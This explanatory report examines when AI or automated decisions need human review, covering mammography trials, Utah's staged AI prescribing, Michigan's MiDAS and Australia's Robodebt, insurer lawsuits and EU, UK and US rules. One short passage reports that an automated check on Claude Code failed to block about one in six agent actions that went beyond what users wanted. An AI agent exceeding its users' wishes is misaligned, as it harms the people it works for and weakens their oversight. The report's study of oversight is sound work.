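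The problem could be worse in practice. The researchers used the patients' confirmed diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would also show some wrong predictions and withhold more right ones. But clinicians may learn what a withheld prediction means. Among those who had used decision-support tools before, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the rest. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference between them and the later cases.

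Insurance claims can create the same problem. If the AI approves the plumbing and the flooring but leaves the carpet blank, the adjuster may take the blank as a reason to refuse the carpet. Handing the whole claim to the adjuster might avoid this. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier study of a wildlife conservation task in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and withholding the output did reduce the harm from wrong advice. Either way, an insurer should measure its adjusters' catch rate on claims the AI has handed over, since it may differ from their rate on ordinary claims.

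### One radiologist, two or none?

The largest tests of dividing cases by risk have been in breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although radiologists are scarce and fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer. AI can decide, based on risk, how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a 10. Earlier results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 44% less reading work for radiologists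 and 29% more detected cancers.

Detecting more cancers could mean that screening finds more tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial's final results therefore focus on interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI was 12% lower, the figure in AusDoc's headline, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial didn't show a reduction. It did show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, the margin the researchers had set in advance. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without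 cancer in both groups.

A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the trial supports dropping the second reader on most scans, but not the first. The threshold rule also applies to a second reader. In the insurance example, the first adjuster misses 40% of the AI's errors. If a second adjuster caught 60% of those, another $8 review would be worthwhile for claims where the AI's chance of error was above 8.3% before the first review. Only the 500 riskiest claims qualify, and reviewing them a second time would cut the total cost from $70,000 to $64,400. However, the second adjuster might catch fewer than 60%, because the errors the first one missed are probably harder to see.

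PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, offers some evidence on dropping both human readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that tagged scans that looked clearly normal, 57% of the total, and raised an alert when a radiologist had judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist could then change the assessment or dismiss the alert. Radiologists still read all the scans, including those tagged normal, and made every decision to call a woman back for more tests.

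Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and about the same share of women were called back. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for scans it had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but the evidence is weaker than that of a randomised trial. Some of the researchers, including Bunk, work for Vara, which makes the system.

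The readings of normal-tagged scans show what a person adds where the AI is most confident. In the AI group, radiologists read 154,891 such scans, called back 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each scan. If both readers took that long, they spent about 170 hours per cancer found. The same calculation for the other scans gives about two and a half hours per cancer. Reading the normal-tagged scans also meant that 1,885 women came back for tests and turned out not to have cancer.

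Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the AI tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. But much of that gain comes from the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and a programme could keep the alerts while still reading every scan. A fairer comparison is with AI screening in which radiologists read everything. Compared with that, leaving the normal-tagged scans unread would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found, or 1.2%, and more than halved the reading work.

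Whether that is acceptable depends on *L*, which is very high for a missed cancer, on what else the radiologists would do with the time, and on how many cancers both they and the AI missed among the normal-tagged scans. Only several years of follow-up can establish that number. Alexander Katalinic, one of the study's researchers, proposed a smaller step, telling Inside Precision Medicine that AI could probably replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only on scans tagged as normal.

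### Can an AI earn the right to decide alone?

An organisation with a new AI has no record from which to estimate how likely the AI is to make a mistake. Staged autonomy addresses this by having people review everything at first, then less as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing this approach with an AI from Nolla Health, which the state approved to prescribe acne treatment under three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

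Adults who use Nolla's app answer questions and scan their faces from five angles. The AI then selects a treatment from a pre-approved list of creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. These limits keep the cost of a mistake low, which makes acne a sensible place to start. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out the stages of the one-year pilot:

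| Stage | Who decides | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI | Every prescription, in daily reviews afterwards |
| Later patients | The AI | A sample of prescriptions, in weekly reviews afterwards |

In the report's terms, the pilot moves from guided review to full automation for the narrow group of patients it accepts. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports the company's own account, which differs in some details. The company promises reviews at least weekly in the second stage. In the third, it promises to review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the AI must agree with physicians on 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state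 must approve the move in writing.

These tests can detect a bad system but are likely to miss a rare danger. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 2,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing among 500 patients. Physicians already know the likely side effects of an acne cream from decades of use. They would learn much less from a pilot of the same size if the AI prescribed heart drugs.

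Physicians' agreement with the AI is also an imperfect measure of its accuracy. They may approve a finished prescription out of automation bias, and the AI would then be allowed to prescribe without review because they hadn't checked its work carefully. A stronger test would have physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's prescription, at least for some patients.

Utah sets a stricter standard for Legion Health's psychiatric renewals. Physicians must check the first 250 requests in advance, and the AI's decisions must match theirs more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians check the next 1,000 afterwards, and the AI must match them more than 99% of the time. Another company, Doctronic, renews a much wider range of drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must verify its first 250 renewals in each class of drug,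 so the AI can't renew asthma inhalers on its own just because it did well with blood pressure pills. An insurer could likewise require its AI to qualify separately for water damage and theft claims.

Utah's agreement with Nolla also makes the company bear some of the cost of its AI's mistakes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This gives Nolla a reason to consider patients' losses when it decides which cases the AI should handle.

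Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that under such schemes human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Under the threshold rule, episodic review is reasonable once the AI's error rate is low, but physicians must still check enough prescriptions to notice if that rate rises. A 10% sample may be too small. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update doubles its error rate from 1% to 2%. Physicians who check 100 of them would expect to find two errors instead of one, but would have about a 40% chance of finding one or none. They could review every prescription for a few weeks after each update, and return the AI to an earlier stage if its error rate has risen.

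## What happens when AI approves or blocks requests by itself?

Many requests need approval before they can go ahead. A state agency checks claims for unemployment benefits, a health insurer authorises treatments, a bank examines transfers for signs of money laundering, and a compliance team reads adverts before they run. An AI that decides by itself can answer each request in seconds, whereas under guided review a sound request may wait days for somebody to read it. But when most requests are sound, automatic blocking does more damage than one would expect from the AI's accuracy.

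### Why an accurate AI can block mostly sound requests

Suppose an AI reviews 10,000 requests, 2% of which break the rules, and it blocks 95% of the violations and approves 95% of the other requests.

| | Violations | Sound requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI blocks | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| AI allows | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 28% of the blocked requests are violations. Although the AI blocks just one sound request in 20, these mistakes add up because sound requests outnumber violations 49 to 1.

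This AI stops 490 sound requests when it makes the final decision. If it only recommends blocks, a reviewer reads the 680 requests it flags, which takes about 113 hours at ten minutes each. Reading all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours. Either way, the AI lets 10 violations through, because the reviewer never sees the requests it allows.

The reviewer will also make mistakes. If she releases 80% of the blocked sound requests and 10% of the blocked violations, the number of sound requests that stay blocked falls from 490 to 98, but 19 more violations get through. Leaving aside her time, the gatekeeper is then better only if a missed violation does more than about 20 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request. That is unlikely for a misleading advert but possible for a transfer that pays for a serious crime.

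The AI's approvals are far more reliable than its blocks. Of the 9,320 requests it allows, about one in 930 is a violation. An organisation could let the AI approve requests alone and have a person review every request it blocks, and 93% of requests would still get an instant answer. This approach depends on violations being rare. If 20% of requests broke the rules, 83% of the AI's blocks would be right, but one in 77 of its approvals would be wrong.

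### Speed, consistency and workarounds

Waiting for review can do as much harm as a refusal. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by the Mackinac Center, reports on a state audit of how Michigan's unemployment agency handled suspected fraud during and after the pandemic. In December 2022, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of those cases. Some of the claims were probably fraudulent, but an honest claimant still waiting for payment was no better off than one the agency had refused.

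A program that follows fixed rules treats identical requests identically, whereas two human reviewers may disagree, as the physicians who rated Penda's clinical notes often did. But if the program applies a rule incorrectly, it gets every such case wrong until somebody changes it, while a reviewer who misunderstands the rule gets only her own cases wrong.

Full automation and human review both encourage workarounds. If an AI rejects an advert that promises "guaranteed returns", a marketing employee can try "assured returns", then "dependable returns", until one version passes. Instant answers make this easy, whereas a person who had read the first version would probably notice. An organisation can look for this problem by counting how often people resubmit a blocked request with small changes. Slow or frequent human review tempts people to avoid the check altogether, as when Claude Code users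 wrote rules that let commands run without a prompt.

A gatekeeper can leave a fuller audit record than a reviewer. It can store each request, the version of the rules it applied and the result, while a reviewer's record may contain only her name and the time she clicked. But a complete log doesn't show that a decision was right, and it is little use to the person affected unless someone explains it. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that Michigan's Auditor General found the unemployment agency needed to explain better to people why it had accused them of fraud.

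### Michigan's false fraud findings

The agency made those accusations through the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. MiDAS predates current AI. FOX 17 found that innocent people had received fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

The state later reviewed all fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015, which involved 49,910 people. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the 62,784 cases in which people received a penalty and did not appeal.

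| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The lower figure for investigators suggests that human review prevented some false findings, but it doesn't show how many, because the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest. And 44% is still very high. Investigators may have trusted the computer's flags too readily or had too little evidence to dispute them.

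In most of the reversed cases, the computer had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud, because the claimant had not meant to cheat. A program can compare a claim with an employer's records, but establishing intent usually requires somebody to ask the claimant what happened. The agency could have automated the search for overpayments and left accusations of fraud to its staff.

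Other reversals came from a mistake about timing. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that people had not earned the money in the weeks when they claimed benefits. An investigator with the same quarterly total could not have known this either until she asked for weekly figures.

The agency's director wrote in a letter that the system had a 93% error rate in its fraud findings, compared with 85% in the completed review (Dale, 2023). Both figures describe fraud findings, not all claims. As in the example of 10,000 requests, a system can judge most people correctly even when most of its accusations are false.

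According to FOX 17, the agency said in the fall of 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. By August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### Robodebt and the wrong rule

Human review would probably have done less to prevent the errors of Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, because the scheme's central rule was wrong. Robodebt also predates current AI and used fixed rules. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019.

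The rule, income averaging, treated a person's earnings as if they were spread evenly over a longer period. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months, then stops working and claims benefits for the other six. Dividing her earnings by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the average makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 every fortnight and owes money back.

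The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, explains that students and people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. These people also often need benefits for part of a year. The inquiry's final report, the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The Commission wrote that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

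IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who took the report's main message to be that a human should have been in the loop. A human reviewer would have helped only if they could question the rule. A caseworker who only checked the sums would have approved the student's debt, because A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. To stop the error, she would have needed the student's payslips and permission to use them instead of the average. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission described the automation as extremely rigid and unable to depart from its defined actions.

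A newer Australian system raises the same concern. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) objects that an automated program now calculates support packages for older people who need care. A human assessor meets the applicant and enters the data but can't override the result.

### Did algorithms replace doctors at US health insurers?

Three large US health insurers face lawsuits over whether their doctors really decide which care to refuse. None of the cases has reached trial, so the central allegations remain unproven.

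The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a tool from the company's subsidiary naviHealth. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

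UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the surviving claims depend on the company's plan documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also disclose staff incentives and records from its internal AI review board, but not the tool's source code or data.

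The court's order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but some or all of the increase could have come from other changes in how the company handled claims.

Potter reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could let one patient stay longer only if others left sooner. A doctor in that position might formally decide each case while the prediction largely determined the decision.

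In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Besides compensation for refused care, the plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying for their insurance. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid because the company had promised a claims review it didn't provide. On this view, members were paying partly for review by a person. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which protects prices that a company has filed with a regulator, but the plaintiffs say it raised this defence too late.

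Humana faces a similar case over the same tool. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge let members pursue claims including fraud and breach of contract, because Humana allegedly failed to tell them it used AI to make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) set October 15, 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' class-action motion, with written arguments continuing until April 2027.

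Cigna's system, PxDx, checks whether the diagnosis on a claim matches the procedure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says the system speeds up approvals and sends mismatches to its medical directors, who review basic information and can sign a refusal. The plaintiffs say the doctors rubber-stamped refusals in batches. They rely on figures from the news organisation ProPublica, cited in NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), of more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, with an average review of 1.2 seconds. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. At that speed, 300,000 reviews would take 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

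In a lawsuit over Cigna's use of algorithms to deny health claims, a judge dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits but let others proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that those claims survived because Cigna requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs' class-action brief.

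Even if Cigna was right that the refused claims fell outside its coverage rules, it could still have broken its promise that a doctor would decide. A doctor could also read every file carefully and still apply a bad rule. An insurer that promises review by a doctor needs records of what the doctor opened, how long she spent and why she agreed, because a signature alone doesn't show how she decided.

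### Why appeals repair so few mistakes

Few people challenge a refusal, even when it is wrong. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. The agency later reversed roughly 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, so it would have been a serious mistake to assume that people who didn't appeal agreed with the findings.

Potter reports a similar pattern in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans for older and disabled Americans. In 2023, these insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. So at least 9% or 10% of all refusals were successfully appealed. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm was involved. In the earlier example, if people appealed only 12% of the 490 wrongly blocked requests and won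 every appeal, 431 would still be blocked.

Appeals are also a poor measure of accuracy. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. These figures don't show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and an appeal can succeed because of new evidence. As with automatic payments, measuring the real error rate would require a random audit.

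A successful appeal may come too late to help. A patient who leaves rehabilitation early can get her money back months later, but not the treatment she missed when she needed it. An organisation can limit this harm by continuing the care, or suspending a penalty, until it decides the appeal.

Robodebt's appeals also failed because a person could win and escape her own debt while the program kept sending the same demand to others. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept using income averaging to raise debts until November 2019. Successful appeals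 need to reach someone who can change or suspend the rule.

The Commission recommended a clear path for people to seek review, plain-language explanations of automated decisions, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Publication would have been especially useful for Robodebt, since an expert could have spotted the flaw in averaging without seeing anyone's file. Publishing the rules for money-laundering checks, however, would also help criminals avoid detection. Banks often can't explain a block to the customer, because many countries forbid them to reveal that they have reported a suspicion. Appeals against these blocks are therefore weak, so a person should examine a blocked transfer without waiting for a complaint.

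### When can AI safely approve requests alone?

The failures in Michigan and Australia involved accusations and debts. Automatic approval of routine requests is much easier to defend, because so much review ends in approval. By Potter's figures, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million decisions on advance approval in 2023 and refused about 6%. If a person spent five minutes on each approved request, the reviews would take about 3.9 million hours, while patients waited for treatment that the insurer was going to allow anyway.

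Claude Code's automated check can approve routine actions without human review. In Anthropic's tests, it rarely blocked safe actions, but it failed to block about one in six actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. These results therefore support automatic approval more strongly for routine work in a project folder than for changes to a company's live database.

Michigan is a larger but less precise example. Its unemployment agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed about 1.5 million of them (72.7%), partly through rules in its MiDAS system. So a system that had produced false accusations could also help clear a backlog. But the number of closed cases doesn't show whether the agency closed them correctly.

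As the threshold rule implies, automatic approval is safest when mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo. An insurer can automatically approve a single physiotherapy session with little risk, but wrongly approving major surgery could expose a patient to serious harm as well as waste a large payment.

A company can take down an online advert within minutes of noticing a misleading claim, but it can't recall a leaflet already delivered to thousands of homes. A bank may never recover a transfer once the money has gone abroad. The AI could briefly hold a suspicious transfer and require a person to decide before a deadline, so that neither the payment nor the refusal becomes final automatically.

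The rules must be clear enough for a program to apply with the information it has. An AI can check whether an advert includes a required warning more reliably than it can judge whether the whole advert will mislead a pensioner. Clear rules can still be wrong, as income averaging was, so someone should test the rules on real cases before the system starts and have the power to suspend them afterwards.

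Approvals need audits too, particularly when someone else pays for the mistakes. Emerson (2026) reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* that six employers are suing UnitedHealth over allegedly improper approvals and undisclosed fees in health plans that the employers fund themselves. The allegations don't establish that automation caused the approvals. But a company that pays claims with an employer's money has less reason to look for wrong payments than one that uses its own.

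## When does the law require a person to decide, and who answers for mistakes?

Most rules on automated decisions apply however accurate the system is, so an insurer could break the law by letting an AI refuse claims alone, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than human adjusters. The rules differ in which decisions they cover and in whether a person must take part before the decision or only if somebody complains afterwards.

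### When a score counts as a decision

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing the homeowner's $4,000 claim would probably qualify, because it determines what her insurer owes her under a contract.

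An organisation may automate such a decision only if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. The case concerns OQ, a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that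 its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court found that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders relied heavily on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Such scoring is therefore unlawful in the EU unless one of the three exceptions applies.

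The judgment's meaning is less clear for an insurer whose adjusters sign what its own AI recommends. If the adjusters almost always follow the AI, its recommendation plays the same determining role as OQ's score. But part of the Court's reasoning depended on two companies being involved, and an insurer that runs its own AI cannot blame another company for its failure to explain a refusal.

### Britain's right of challenge

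Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

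Under the UK's amended text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), an organisation can automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells them about the decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, so a health insurer that wants to use AI to refuse treatment based on medical records needs either the patient's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis plus a substantial public interest.

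The new text also defines a decision as "solely automated" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. A parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same test but covers legal effects only when they are adverse.

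Much of the detail will come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It published draft guidance for consultation on March 31, 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), this guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that build and use them. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that score people for credit, screen job applicants or set prices for life and health insurance, and AI in many medical devices. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the homeowner's insurer, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include claims for property damage.

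Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

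These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but an amendment in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Hospitals may need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

McClune (2026) complains in the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says who the overseer should be or how to enforce the requirement. That is slightly unfair, because the Act lists the qualities an overseer needs and lets national authorities impose fines. But it doesn't specify how many of the AI's mistakes an overseer has to catch.

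The Act also differs from Article 22 in that its duties apply even when a person makes the decision, which matters for guided review. A bank whose loan officers decide every application with help from a high-risk AI will still have to tell applicants about the AI and, if it contributed to a harmful decision, explain its role on request. The one partial exception is that a developer can argue that a system on the list only does preparatory work and is therefore not high-risk, but this argument fails if the system profiles people.

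### California's two rules and their relatives

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on January 1, 2026, and businesses that already use the technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. They cover decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, education, work and healthcare, but not insurance claims. A business must tell people in advance that it uses the technology and explain its decisions on request. It must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

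California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, bars a health insurer's AI from denying, delaying or modifying care when the insurer reviews whether that care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can make those decisions. The professional must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The AI can't rely only on data about groups of patients. Insurers can still use AI to speed up approvals.

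SB 1120 would not have settled the dispute over nH Predict, the tool at issue in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Nebraska forbids health insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial, so a quick human signature might be enough. Texas forbids automated systems to make a denial, even in part. Of the three, Arizona's law comes closest to describing the work the doctor has to do. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

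### Would 200 approvals an hour count as review?

Suppose a reviewer spends an hour approving an AI's recommendations, one every 18 seconds. Whether the law treats her as the decision-maker depends on her competence, the information she considers and her power to change the result.

Regulators have explained what they expect of human reviewers under the GDPR and its UK version. According to the ICO, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, wants a reviewer to have the authority and capability to change the decision. In 2019, the ICO also said that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the AI's recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* adds that the reviewer must have real influence before the decision takes effect. The table compares these expectations with the other rules.

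| Rule | Competence | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as regulators read it | Able to judge the case | All the relevant data | Authority to change the decision |
| UK rules, as the ICO reads them | Competent to alter the decision | Weighs and interprets the recommendation | Real influence before it takes effect |
| EU AI Act | Competent and trained | Understands the system's limits and output | Can override the output or stop the system |
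| California privacy rules | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | Authority to make or change the decision |
| SB 1120 | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Treating clinician's recommendation, history, circumstances | Only the professional can refuse |

The reviewer who handles 200 recommendations an hour might easily meet the first and last conditions. She could be an experienced adjuster with full authority to overrule the AI, but she wouldn't have time to take in the information she needs. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can do ten in an hour, so she has to approve at least 190 recommendations without one. California's privacy rules would require her to review and analyse the output and other relevant information, which she can't do for files she hasn't opened. If the recommendations were refusals of medical care,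 SB 1120 would require her to consider each patient's history, and she could hardly do that for 200 patients in an hour.

The speed alone doesn't prove a violation, because none of these rules sets a minimum time. Eighteen seconds might be enough if the reviewer only has to compare two dates that the AI has placed side by side. But in the homeowner's case the dates aren't enough, because a note from the plumber could explain the mismatch. A regulator would want to know what the file contained, what the reviewer opened and what happened when she disagreed.

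She would be harder to judge under the EU AI Act. Article 26 doesn't mention time, although a regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, because a reviewer can take a course on it and still approve 1,000 recommendations in an afternoon.

Her approval rate, like an override rate, doesn't show whether she is checking. The same is true of the evidence in OQ's case, where the Court gave weight to the fact that banks almost always followed a low score. Tests with planted errors could show whether anyone is checking, but none of the rules in the table expressly requires them.

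### The incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer

Rules that apply only to solely automated decisions give organisations a reason to add a person, even if that person does nothing useful. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims a year. Its adjusters would need 10,000 hours to spend six minutes reviewing each refusal, but only 500 hours to sign each one in 18 seconds. If the insurer can describe the signed refusals as human decisions, it avoids the duties to tell customers about the automation, hear their side and have someone reconsider.

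If an AI openly refuses a homeowner's claim, she has a right to ask for a person to review it. She should keep that right if an adjuster signs the AI's refusal after spending only 18 seconds on her file, because a token review legally leaves the decision solely automated. But the letter she receives has the adjuster's name at the bottom, and she has no way of knowing how briefly he looked, so she would be worse off than if the AI had openly refused the claim itself.

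It is hard to tell how common this is. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. Many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead. The ICO takes this as a sign that many systems keep some human involvement, and doesn't accuse anyone of evasion. It also cites figures in which 84% of organisations using AI report checking its outputs and 67% report significant checking. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many errors the checks catch.

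In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point to a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for some people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say their systems had a "human in the loop" without explaining what that human did. The European Commission later withdrew the proposal.

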